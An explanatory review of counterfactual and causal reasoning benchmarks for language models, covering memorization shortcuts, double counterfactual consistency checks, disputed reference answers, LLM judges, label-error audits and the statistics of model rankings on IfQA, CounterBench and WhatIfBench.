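Many of the study's other errors gave a definite wrong answer instead of hedging. In one set of cases where the correct answer was "increase", 72% of the wrong answers were "decrease". One of the hardest cases, which models answered correctly only 39% of the time, was about fining parents who collect their children late from daycare. In a well-known experiment, such fines made parents late *more* often, perhaps because they came to see the fine as a price for extra care. The error shows that the models relied on a plausible general belief about fines, which would have given the right answer in many other cases.

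### Can a model pass by remembering?

A right answer can be just as misleading. *A Critical Review of Causal Reasoning Benchmarks for Large Language Models* (Yang, Shirvaikar and colleagues, 2024) examined 39 benchmarks and tasks and argues that many can probably be passed by recalling knowledge. One question describes a block resting on a single support and asks what happens if somebody removes the support. A model may have been trained on many descriptions of falling objects, so it can answer without working anything out. The review also criticizes CRASS, where a model can get the treasure-chest question right just by associating "not opened" with "closed".

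A right answer may not come from reasoning. In an experiment on what people feed their animals, models' scores fell when researchers replaced a precise word such as "cats" with a vaguer one such as "pets", which suggests that the models had relied on associations between particular words. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had also memorized much or all of a well-known collection of causes and effects.

A faulty question can reward the same shortcuts. One item from e-CARE, another of the benchmarks, asks for the cause of "She sells rose seeds for a living." The choices are that Maria plants a lot of roses, and that the woman's husband thought she would be rich because she had reported a great harvest. The reference answer is the first. Neither choice explains much, but a model could pick the reference answer just because it and the question both mention roses.

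The review shows that models *could* pass many benchmarks by recall alone, but not that they did. Relying on recall isn't always cheating, either. Nobody can answer the Everest question without knowing K2's height, and the reviewers accept that causal reasoning needs such knowledge. A good benchmark asks questions that recall alone can't answer, so that a model also has to reason from what it knows.

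Benchmark makers have tried three ways to prevent models from recalling answers. The simplest is to replace familiar nouns with nonsense, as in some versions of CLadder. This works, but the benchmark can then no longer test whether a model can combine a false premise with real knowledge.

Other researchers write new questions. In 2024, Haoang Chi and colleagues built CausalProbe from texts that were probably too recent to be in the training data of the models they tested, and the models scored much lower than on older benchmarks. This protection against memorized answers lasts only until developers train new models on later text.

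The third way is to alter existing questions. *RE-IMAGINE* does this for the word problems in GSM8K. In one of them, a woman's ducks lay 16 eggs a day. She eats three, bakes muffins with four, and sells the rest for $2 each, so she earns (16 − 3 − 4) × 2 = $18. The altered question is made as follows:

1. A language model turns the problem into a short computer program.
2. Another program changes one value, such as the number of eggs in the muffins. With six instead of four, running the code gives (16 − 3 − 6) × 2 = $14.
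3. A language model adds the change to the original problem as a supposition.
4. The language model translates the new problem back into code, and the researchers keep it only if the code gives the same answer.

Most models got about 95% of the original problems right. Nearly all of them lost around 10 points when only the numbers in the text changed, although the method of solution stayed the same. One likely reason is that the models had memorized the published problems. Another may be that random numbers make the arithmetic more awkward than numbers a person would choose.

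Accuracy fell further when the change appeared as a supposition that contradicted the original text. The extra step can't fully explain this, because models did worse on altered problems with three steps than on original problems with seven. Faulty questions can't fully explain it either. The researchers found that 6.67% of the counterfactual problems in a sample were invalid, but the drop remained even after they credited the models with that share of the marks.

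However, some of the drop came from unfamiliarity. Most models did much better when the worked examples in the prompt included altered problems as well as original ones. A few examples are unlikely to teach a model to reason, but they can show it what to do with a sentence that contradicts an earlier one.

Yamin and colleagues observed their small models using a shortcut that doesn't rely on memory, which is to repeat whatever the premise just mentioned. A model with this habit would correctly answer "Italy" to the question about Paris and the Eiffel Tower. But if the premise were that New York is in Canada, it would wrongly place the tower in Canada. Premises that change the answer are needed to catch recall, but a benchmark also needs irrelevant premises to catch this shortcut.

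### A check that needs no reference answer

All these remedies require somebody to supply the right answers. *Better Think Thrice* (Lin, Xu and colleagues, 2026) proposes a check that doesn't need them, called double counterfactual consistency. The model answers a question, changes the premise and answers again, then undoes the change and answers a third time. If it has reasoned correctly throughout, its first and third answers should match.

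For example, one question describes a shop that sells 40 televisions. A quarter are smart TVs, an eighth are analogue and the rest are OLED, so there are 40 − 10 − 5 = 25 OLED TVs. Microsoft's Phi-4 model answered 25. It then worked through a variant in which a promotion sold five more smart TVs while the total stayed at 40, and answered 20. Finally, it reversed this change and answered 25 again, so it passed.

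Lin and colleagues treat consistency, the share of questions on which a model passes, as a measure of causal reasoning separate from accuracy. On GSM8K, most models had higher accuracy than consistency, which the researchers interpret as a sign of memorization. On a benchmark of short computer programs, consistency was generally higher than accuracy.

A failure can have a less serious cause, though. In another problem, a woman had 62 toys, including 14 bouncy balls. Phi-4 changed the total to 70 and correctly got 22 balls. When it had to restore the original problem, it set the total back to 62 but also reduced the number of stuffed animals from eight to six, so it got 16 balls instead of 14. Each calculation was right for the problem Phi-4 had written. The model failed at undoing its own change, which is a different skill from working out the effects of somebody else's premise.

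A model can also pass with a wrong answer. In one question, Randolph is 55 and Sydney is 50. Randolph reveals his age only if he is at least 63 years older than Sydney, and otherwise his age counts as 0. He is five years older, so the correct answer is 0. A small Llama model treated 55 as at least 63 and answered 55. It answered the changed version with "cannot be determined", failed to undo the change, and then answered 55 again. It passed because its first and third answers matched.

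This case was extreme because Lin's team had trained the model to match its first and third answers, and had deliberately continued for longer than they recommend, so it had probably learned to copy. But models can also repeat mistakes without special training. *Decomposing Wrong-Consensus Agreement in LLM Self-Consistency* (2026) points out that a model can choose the same plausible wrong option in every attempt at a question. In *Thinking Fast, Thinking Wrong*, taking the most common of ten answers raised accuracy only from 79.6% to 80.5%, because the models kept making the same errors.

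Checking for consistency can still improve answers. Lin's team had models try again until their first and third answers matched, which took about four attempts on average. This improved most models' accuracy on altered GSM8K problems, though Qwen models sometimes did worse unless the researchers removed the worked examples from the prompt. On altered programming problems, it made Llama models more accurate and others less accurate.

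The check is least informative about the counterfactual answer. Suppose a model correctly says that the time difference between Los Angeles and Paris is usually nine hours. It then imagines Los Angeles on the east coast and answers six, and imagines it moved back and answers nine. Another model answers nine all three times because it assumes that the city keeps its time zone when it moves. Both models pass the check, and so would a model that gave an impossible counterfactual answer, such as forty hours.

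## How much do disputed reference answers affect scores and rankings?

On a test of 700 questions, one disputed reference answer changes a model's score by only about 0.14 percentage points. But leading models often finish only a few questions apart, so a few dozen disputed answers can decide which of them comes first. Whether they do depends on how the grader treats good replies that aren't among the reference answers, and on whether the models answer the disputed questions differently.

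### A defensible answer that isn't on the list

The *IfQA* question about the video game *Elmo's ABCs* has two defensible answers. Yu and colleagues' accepted answer was 1999 in May 2023 and 2001 that December. Under exact match, a model that answered 1999 would have scored a point in May but not in December.

Exact match at least treats every model alike. Human graders often have to rely on the reference answers too. The guidelines in *Judging the Judges* (2024) tell them to accept a reply if it means the same as one of the reference answers, so they must fail an equally good reply that means something different.

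A model judge is less predictable because it may favor an answer other than the reference. *Judging Against the Reference* (Lee, Hwang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether judges follow a reference answer that contradicts what they learned in training. The study replaced the correct answers to questions from four existing benchmarks with wrong ones. Where the correct answer was the goalkeeper Gianluigi Buffon, for example, the replacement might be another goalkeeper, Jens Lehmann, or somebody with no connection to football. Each judge then graded one reply that named Buffon and one that named the replacement. A judge that followed its instructions would accept only the reply that named the replacement.

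The table shows how often five of the 13 judges graded correctly by this standard on SciQ, a set of science questions. The wrong answers here came from other SciQ questions.

| Judge | With the original reference answer | With a wrong reference answer |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 96.0% | 36.2% |
| GPT-4o | 98.5% | 49.8% |
| Qwen3 30B | 98.6% | 49.3% |
| Qwen3 30B, reasoning version | 99.0% | 85.2% |
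| GPT-5 | 97.6% | 95.3% |

In most of the mistakes, the judge rejected a reply that matched the new reference answer. Lee and colleagues conclude that every judge is vulnerable, but GPT-5 lost at most 2.8 points on any of the four benchmarks, so the problem may be much smaller with current judges.

The reference answer to a counterfactual question often contradicts a familiar fact. A judge that favors known facts over the reference could reject "K2" as the highest mountain because Everest is higher. But the Everest question states the premise that makes K2 correct, while the altered questions gave the judges no reason to accept Lehmann. The researchers mention counterfactual benchmarks as one motive for their study but didn't test any, so the study doesn't show how often judges make this mistake.

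A judge that follows the reference answer will grade badly when that answer is wrong. In *No Free Labels*, Krumdick, Lovering and colleagues (2025) measured how badly. They had finance professionals write 160 questions with answers and grade models' replies. One question is about telephones leased for two years from April 2023 for a total of $21,000. The cost for the nine months from April to December is 21,000 × 9/24 = $7,875. If the reference answer were $10,500, the cost for a full year, a judge that followed it would fail every correct reply.

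The researchers gave judges several kinds of reference answer, including some edited to contain errors that changed the result. The table shows how closely the judges' grades agreed with the experts', measured by Cohen's kappa, on questions that GPT-4o could answer. The set also includes some mathematics and reasoning questions from MT-Bench, an older benchmark.

| Reference answer given to the judge | Agreement with experts |
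|---|---|
| Correct, written by a person | 0.69 |
| Correct, written by GPT-4o | 0.61 |
| None | 0.46 |
| The answer to a different question | 0.50 |
| Edited to be wrong | 0.21 |

Giving judges a plausible but wrong reference answer did more harm than giving them none. Judges occasionally noticed the error and accepted a correct reply anyway, which Krumdick and colleagues call "overruling" the reference. More often, judges that accepted a correct reply did so by mistake, for example by treating it as a match for the reference.

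Letting the judge overrule the reference answer helps when that answer is plainly wrong. On a disputed counterfactual question, it only replaces the benchmark makers' opinion with the judge's, which is least reliable on hard questions. When GPT-4o had to pick the correct reply from a pair on questions it couldn't answer itself, its agreement with the experts was 0.83 with a human reference answer, 0.30 with no reference, and 0.16 with its own answer as the reference.

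### When more than one grade is reasonable

Benchmark makers usually choose a judge model by comparing its grades with people's. *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy* (Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues, 2025) shows that this method can select the wrong judge when the human graders see more than one reasonable grade but have to pick one.

Suppose 60 of 100 people call a comment "not toxic" and 40 call it "toxic". The totals would be the same whether each person saw only one reasonable grade or the 60 thought both were reasonable and picked the milder one. The researchers prove that no one can tell from such totals how many people saw both grades as reasonable, unless the instructions say what to do in that situation.

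Their alternative is to ask graders for every grade they consider reasonable. Across 11 grading tasks and nine commercial models, judges chosen by the usual method performed as much as 31% worse than judges chosen by this one. In an earlier version of the study, with eight models, Guerdan and colleagues found that Mistral Small ranked seventh at grading toxicity under the usual method but first under the alternative.

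These results are partly simulated. The researchers knew which grade each person picked but not which others that person would have found reasonable, so they tried a range of assumptions about how many people who picked one grade would also have accepted another. The true loss from the usual method could be smaller or larger, depending on how many actually would have.

The same idea applies to writing reference answers. A benchmark's makers could ask annotators which answers a careful person might give for the time difference between Paris and an eastern Los Angeles, instead of asking for the time difference itself. An annotator who would have written "six" might then list both six and nine. Asking for sets of answers takes more effort, but may not be necessary for every question. In the simulations, grading about 100 items both ways was enough to correct most of the error in choosing a judge.

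### When the majority's opinion is the reference answer

BIG-Bench, a large collection of tasks released in 2022, includes a causal judgement task whose reference answers are those most people gave. The task consists of short stories, many from experiments in psychology and philosophy, with yes-or-no questions about who or what caused an outcome.

A well-known story from this research shows why the majority's opinion can differ from a simple counterfactual test. A university department lets administrative staff, but not professors, take pens from the receptionist's desk. An administrative assistant and a professor each take a pen, and later the receptionist has none left when she needs one. She would have had a pen if either of them had not taken one. Yet most people say the professor caused the problem and the assistant didn't, apparently because only the professor broke a rule.

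Models are asked how a typical person would answer, so the majority's opinion is the right answer. It would be a poor answer if they were asked what actually caused the problem, because philosophers disagree about whether breaking a rule can make somebody more of a cause. Yang and colleagues, whose review of causal benchmarks includes this task, also object that multiple-choice tasks like it restrict a model to a few options.

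Scoring answers against the most common verdict also ignores how many people gave that verdict. In the experiment with two switches and a light, 66% of participants gave the most common verdict on one sentence, but only 41% did on another. A benchmark that scored answers this way would mark 34% of the participants wrong on the first sentence and 59% on the second, so a model that scored 60% on such questions might be reasoning just as people do.

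Small panels add another source of error. If 60% of all people would answer yes to a question, most members of a five-person panel will still answer no about 32% of the time. With 25 people, this happens about 15% of the time. Publishing the number of votes for each answer is an easy way to reduce both problems.

### How often are reference answers wrong?

Recent audits have found very different error rates. About 3% of SimpleQA's questions were faulty. Krumdick and colleagues checked 40 reference answers that GPT-4 had written for MT-Bench and found that 15 (37.5%) had a wrong result or invalid reasoning.

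*Data Quality in RVL-CDIP* (2026) estimates a label error rate of 10.5% in RVL-CDIP, a popular benchmark for classifying scanned documents. One model scores 98.8% on it, so the model must have reproduced most of the wrong labels. It could do so partly because 35.2% of the test pages have a near-duplicate in the training data. A very high score on a faulty benchmark can therefore be a reason for suspicion.

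Where labels record a judgement, the error rate depends on how strict the auditor is. HH-RLHF consists of pairs of chatbot replies, each labelled with the one a person preferred. *First-Order In-Context Shapley* (2026) selected 450 suspicious pairs from the 8,552 in the HH-RLHF test set and had three models check them. Gemini 3.1 Pro found 191 errors. At least two of the models agreed on 118 errors, and all three agreed on only 38.

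*Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* (2026) describes a way to find suspicious questions with less work, by looking for those that stronger models get wrong more often than weaker ones. Of the questions flagged this way, 81% had a wrong label or were a matter of opinion, compared with 3% of the others. The method might well flag the LeBron James question, since a stronger model's answer is more likely to reflect that he was a free agent. It wouldn't flag a faulty question if models of every strength gave the reference answer.

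Auditors also need to decide whether an error comes from the model, the grader or the benchmark, as *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (2026) does. It counts a missing assumption as a benchmark error if a solver needs it to reach the intended answer and can't infer it unambiguously from the problem. By that rule, the LeBron James question is faulty because it doesn't say that his contract continued. *HLE-Verified* (2026), an audit of the benchmark Humanity's Last Exam, also includes missing conditions and insufficient information among its types of error.

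Correcting errors in a benchmark sometimes changes its rankings. *Follow the Policy, Fail the Benchmark* (2026) cites an audit of questions about databases in which corrections changed the order of the methods tested. *Hard or Mislabeled?* (2026) accepted corrected labels as well as the original ones on ImageNet-A, a benchmark of difficult photographs, but the order of 103 image models stayed almost the same and the best model gained only 0.4 points. Those corrections came from model judges that missed almost all the errors a person found, so the result is weak evidence that errors don't matter.

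Nobody appears to have published an independent audit that gives an error rate for IfQA, CRASS or CounterBench. The closest thing is RE-IMAGINE's own check, which found 6.67% of its sampled counterfactual problems invalid. Yang and colleagues criticize individual items in e-CARE but don't estimate how common such items are. In one item, a woman sends her boyfriend a crying emoticon and he calls to comfort her. The reference explanation is that emoticons are combinations of characters that represent emotions, which barely explains why he called.

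An audit of counterfactual questions would need to report separately how often the reference answer is wrong on any reasonable reading, as with an error in subtraction, and how often it is defensible but another answer is too. Finding those other answers requires people who know the subject.

### Twenty-three questions on IfQA

Wang and colleagues, who made WhatIfBench, also ran their six models on IfQA and CounterBench. The scores show that a small change would be enough to reorder a ranking.

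| Model | *IfQA*, exact match | Correct answers, if there were 700 questions | CounterBench, accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Max | 93.00% | 651 | 76.74% |
| GPT-5.5 | 92.57% | 648 | 83.57% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 91.86% | 643 | 79.97% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 90.43% | 633 | 85.71% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 90.00% | 630 | 78.33% |
| GLM-5.1 | 89.71% | 628 | 80.00% |

The figure of 700 questions is inferred from the six *IfQA* percentages, because it is the smallest number that could produce all of them. It is also close to the size of one of the official test sets from Yu and colleagues, which has 701 questions. If 700 is right, only 23 questions separate the first model from the last, and Qwen3-Max leads GPT-5.5 by three.

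Chance could account for much of this. A different set of 700 questions of the same kind would have given somewhat different scores. The usual measure of this variation is the standard error, where p is the score and n the number of questions:

standard error = √(p(1 − p) / n)

The standard error for Qwen3-Max is √(0.93 × 0.07 / 700), or about 1.0 percentage point, and for GLM-5.1 it is about 1.1. If all six models were equally good and made their mistakes independently, the best and worst scores would still be about 2.7 points apart on average. The actual gap is 3.3 points.

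Disputed reference answers come on top of this. The gap of 23 questions is 3.3% of the benchmark, so if 3% to 4% of the reference answers were disputable (21 to 28 questions), they could decide the whole order. How much they would change it depends on how the models answer:

- If all six give the same defensible answer that isn't on the list, accepting it raises every score equally and leaves the order alone.
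- If there are 28 disputed questions with two defensible answers each, and the models choose between them at random, two equally good models will typically differ by about four questions. That is enough to swap Qwen3-Max with GPT-5.5, or Gemini 3.1 Pro with either of its neighbours, but not to close a gap of 23.
- If one model usually follows the continuation rule and another usually points out that the outcome is open, nearly all the disputed questions will favour the same model. Accepting both answers could then close the gap. If the makers replaced the listed answers instead, 12 questions could reverse the order of the first and last models, because each change would take a point from one and give it to the other.

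A 3% to 4% rate of disputable reference answers is plausible. SimpleQA's rate of faulty questions was nearly as high after much stricter checks, and the *IfQA* workers spent only about three minutes on each question. The two clearest cases, LeBron James and *Elmo's ABCs*, are among the dozen or so questions that Yu's team chose to print. If 21 of the 700 reference answers were disputable, they could account for up to 43% of the 49 Qwen3-Max replies that were marked wrong.

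Wang's team also doesn't say whether the models saw the Wikipedia passages. A model given the passage can copy most answers from it, while a model without it has to recall facts such as how many countries had a 7-Eleven in July 2020. In 2023, GPT-3 scored 27.4% without passages, and a system that retrieved its own passages scored 36.2%. Models have improved a lot since then, but exact-match scores above 90% are still surprising, because people who were given the passage scored only 77.0% on *SQuAD*. The *IfQA* answers are easier to match because they are shorter and include alternative spellings. The models may also have had the passages, or they may have seen the questions and answers in training, as these have been public since 2023.

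### Different abilities or noise?

Wang and colleagues compared each benchmark's ranking of models with the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, a measure of general capability. The rank correlation was 0.94 for WhatIfBench, 0.37 for CounterBench and 0.09 for IfQA. Wang and colleagues suggest that the three benchmarks "capture complementary capabilities".

Six models are very few for such a comparison. Only six of the 720 possible orders give a correlation of 0.94 or more, so WhatIfBench's result is unlikely to be luck. But a random order would give a correlation at least as far from zero as CounterBench's about half the time, and as IfQA's about nine times in ten. Those two correlations therefore can't be distinguished from zero, and the two benchmarks could have almost any relationship with general capability.

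The result for *IfQA* depends mostly on one model. With six models and no ties, the rank correlation is:

1 − (sum of the squared differences in rank) / 35

Only one order on the index fits the three published correlations: GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7, Gemini 3.1 Pro, DeepSeek V4 Pro, GLM-5.1 and Qwen3-Max, from first to last. For *IfQA*, the squared differences in rank add up to 32. Qwen3-Max accounts for 25 of that total because it is first on *IfQA* and last on the index. The correlation for the other five models is 0.90.

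The next table shows what would happen to *IfQA*'s correlation if Qwen3-Max had answered fewer questions correctly and the other scores had stayed the same.

| Correct answers lost by Qwen3-Max | Its new rank on *IfQA* | Correlation with the index |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.09 |
| 4 | 2 | 0.37 |
| 9 | 3 | 0.60 |
| 19 | 4 | 0.71 |
| 22 | 5 | 0.89 |
| 24 | 6 | 0.94 |

Four questions would bring *IfQA* level with CounterBench, and 24 would bring it level with WhatIfBench. Because every model scores near the maximum on *IfQA*, sampling error and a few disputed answers would be enough to produce the figure of 0.09, so it is no evidence that *IfQA* measures a separate ability.

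Even if Qwen3-Max's lead is real, it may not come from better reasoning about counterfactuals. The model may have seen the answers. The item-response audit found that one model built to grade replies agreed with 78% of the wrong labels the audit had detected, compared with 38% for similar models. The auditors saw this as a possible sign that the model had trained on the benchmark. Qwen3-Max would raise the same suspicion if it chose the listed answer on disputed *IfQA* questions much more often than the other five models did.

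On CounterBench, DeepSeek V4 Pro leads Qwen3-Max by nine points. With 1,200 questions, the standard error of that difference would be about 1.6 points, so noise is a poor explanation for the gap. This makes the researchers' interpretation more plausible here, but the models could differ in how they read phrases such as "together cause" rather than in how well they reason.

GLM-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.7 are only 0.03 points apart on CounterBench, but one answer out of 1,200 is worth 0.08 points. The two scores therefore can't both be simple percentages of the same 1,200 questions. The researchers may have left out some replies or averaged the results in another way. Wang's team reports 83.57% for GPT-5.5, while Clarke's team found that OpenAI's 2026 models scored near 50%. That gap of more than 30 points is much larger than any gap between the six models. Differences in prompts or answer formats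 may explain it.

WhatIfBench's correlation of 0.94 with a general index doesn't prove that it is a good counterfactual benchmark, since a test of essay writing might also rank GPT-5.5 first and the weaker models last. The correlation suggests that WhatIfBench mostly measures general ability, which is hard to reconcile with the claim that it measures something the index misses.

### What better reporting would show

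Benchmark makers could answer many of these questions with information they already have or could collect cheaply. They could start by having several people answer each benchmark question without seeing the reference answer, then publishing how many gave each reply. A model's error on a question where 95% of people agreed would then count as stronger evidence than an error on one where 55% did.

These replies would also help the makers list every defensible answer. Yu and colleagues already accept more than one answer to some questions, and their form had extra boxes for alternatives. But the worker who wrote the question also had to think of the alternatives, and someone who has just written "Cavaliers" is poorly placed to notice other possible answers. With a longer list, exact match would accept more good replies, and a model judge would need to overrule the reference less often.

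The makers could then publish scores with and without the disputed questions. Suppose that 28 of the 700 *IfQA* questions were disputed, that Qwen3-Max gave the listed answer to 24 of them and GLM-5.1 to 8, and that all their other replies to those questions were defensible. The totals are real, but the other numbers are invented.

| Scoring rule | Qwen3-Max | GLM-5.1 | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Listed answers only | 651 of 700 (93.0%) | 628 of 700 (89.7%) | 3.3 points |
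| Disputed questions removed | 627 of 672 (93.3%) | 620 of 672 (92.3%) | 1.0 point |
| Any defensible answer accepted | 655 of 700 (93.6%) | 648 of 700 (92.6%) | 1.0 point |

In this case, more than two-thirds of the published gap would come from the choice of reference answers. If the gap had stayed near 3.3 points under all three rules, readers would not need to worry about the disputed questions.

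Error bars should take account of the fact that the models answered the same questions. Questions that both models got right, or both got wrong, say nothing about which is better. If b is the number that only one model answered correctly and c the number that only the other did, the standard error of the difference between their scores is:

√(b + c − (b − c)² / n) / n

If Qwen3-Max alone was right on 33 questions and GLM-5.1 alone on 10, the gap would be 3.3 points, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.5 to 5.1. If those counts were 67 and 44, the gap would be the same, but the interval would run from about 0.3 to 6.2. The published percentages are consistent with both cases. They are still enough to show that Qwen3-Max's lead of three questions over GPT-5.5 is too small to separate the two models. Even if GPT-5.5 missed every question that Qwen3-Max missed and only three others, a difference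 of three questions could easily be chance.

These error bars cover only the random variation from which questions were in the test, not errors in the reference answers. If the makers wrote 7,000 more questions in the same way, the standard error would shrink to about 0.3 points, but habitually listing the continuation of the earlier state as the only answer would still favour the same models by the same amount.

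Permanently deleting the disputed questions would remove this advantage, but it would also change what the benchmark tests. The questions about LeBron James and Los Angeles would probably go, while the one about two drivers switching places on the starting grid would stay. The benchmark would then have fewer questions that require models to work out what else the premise would change.
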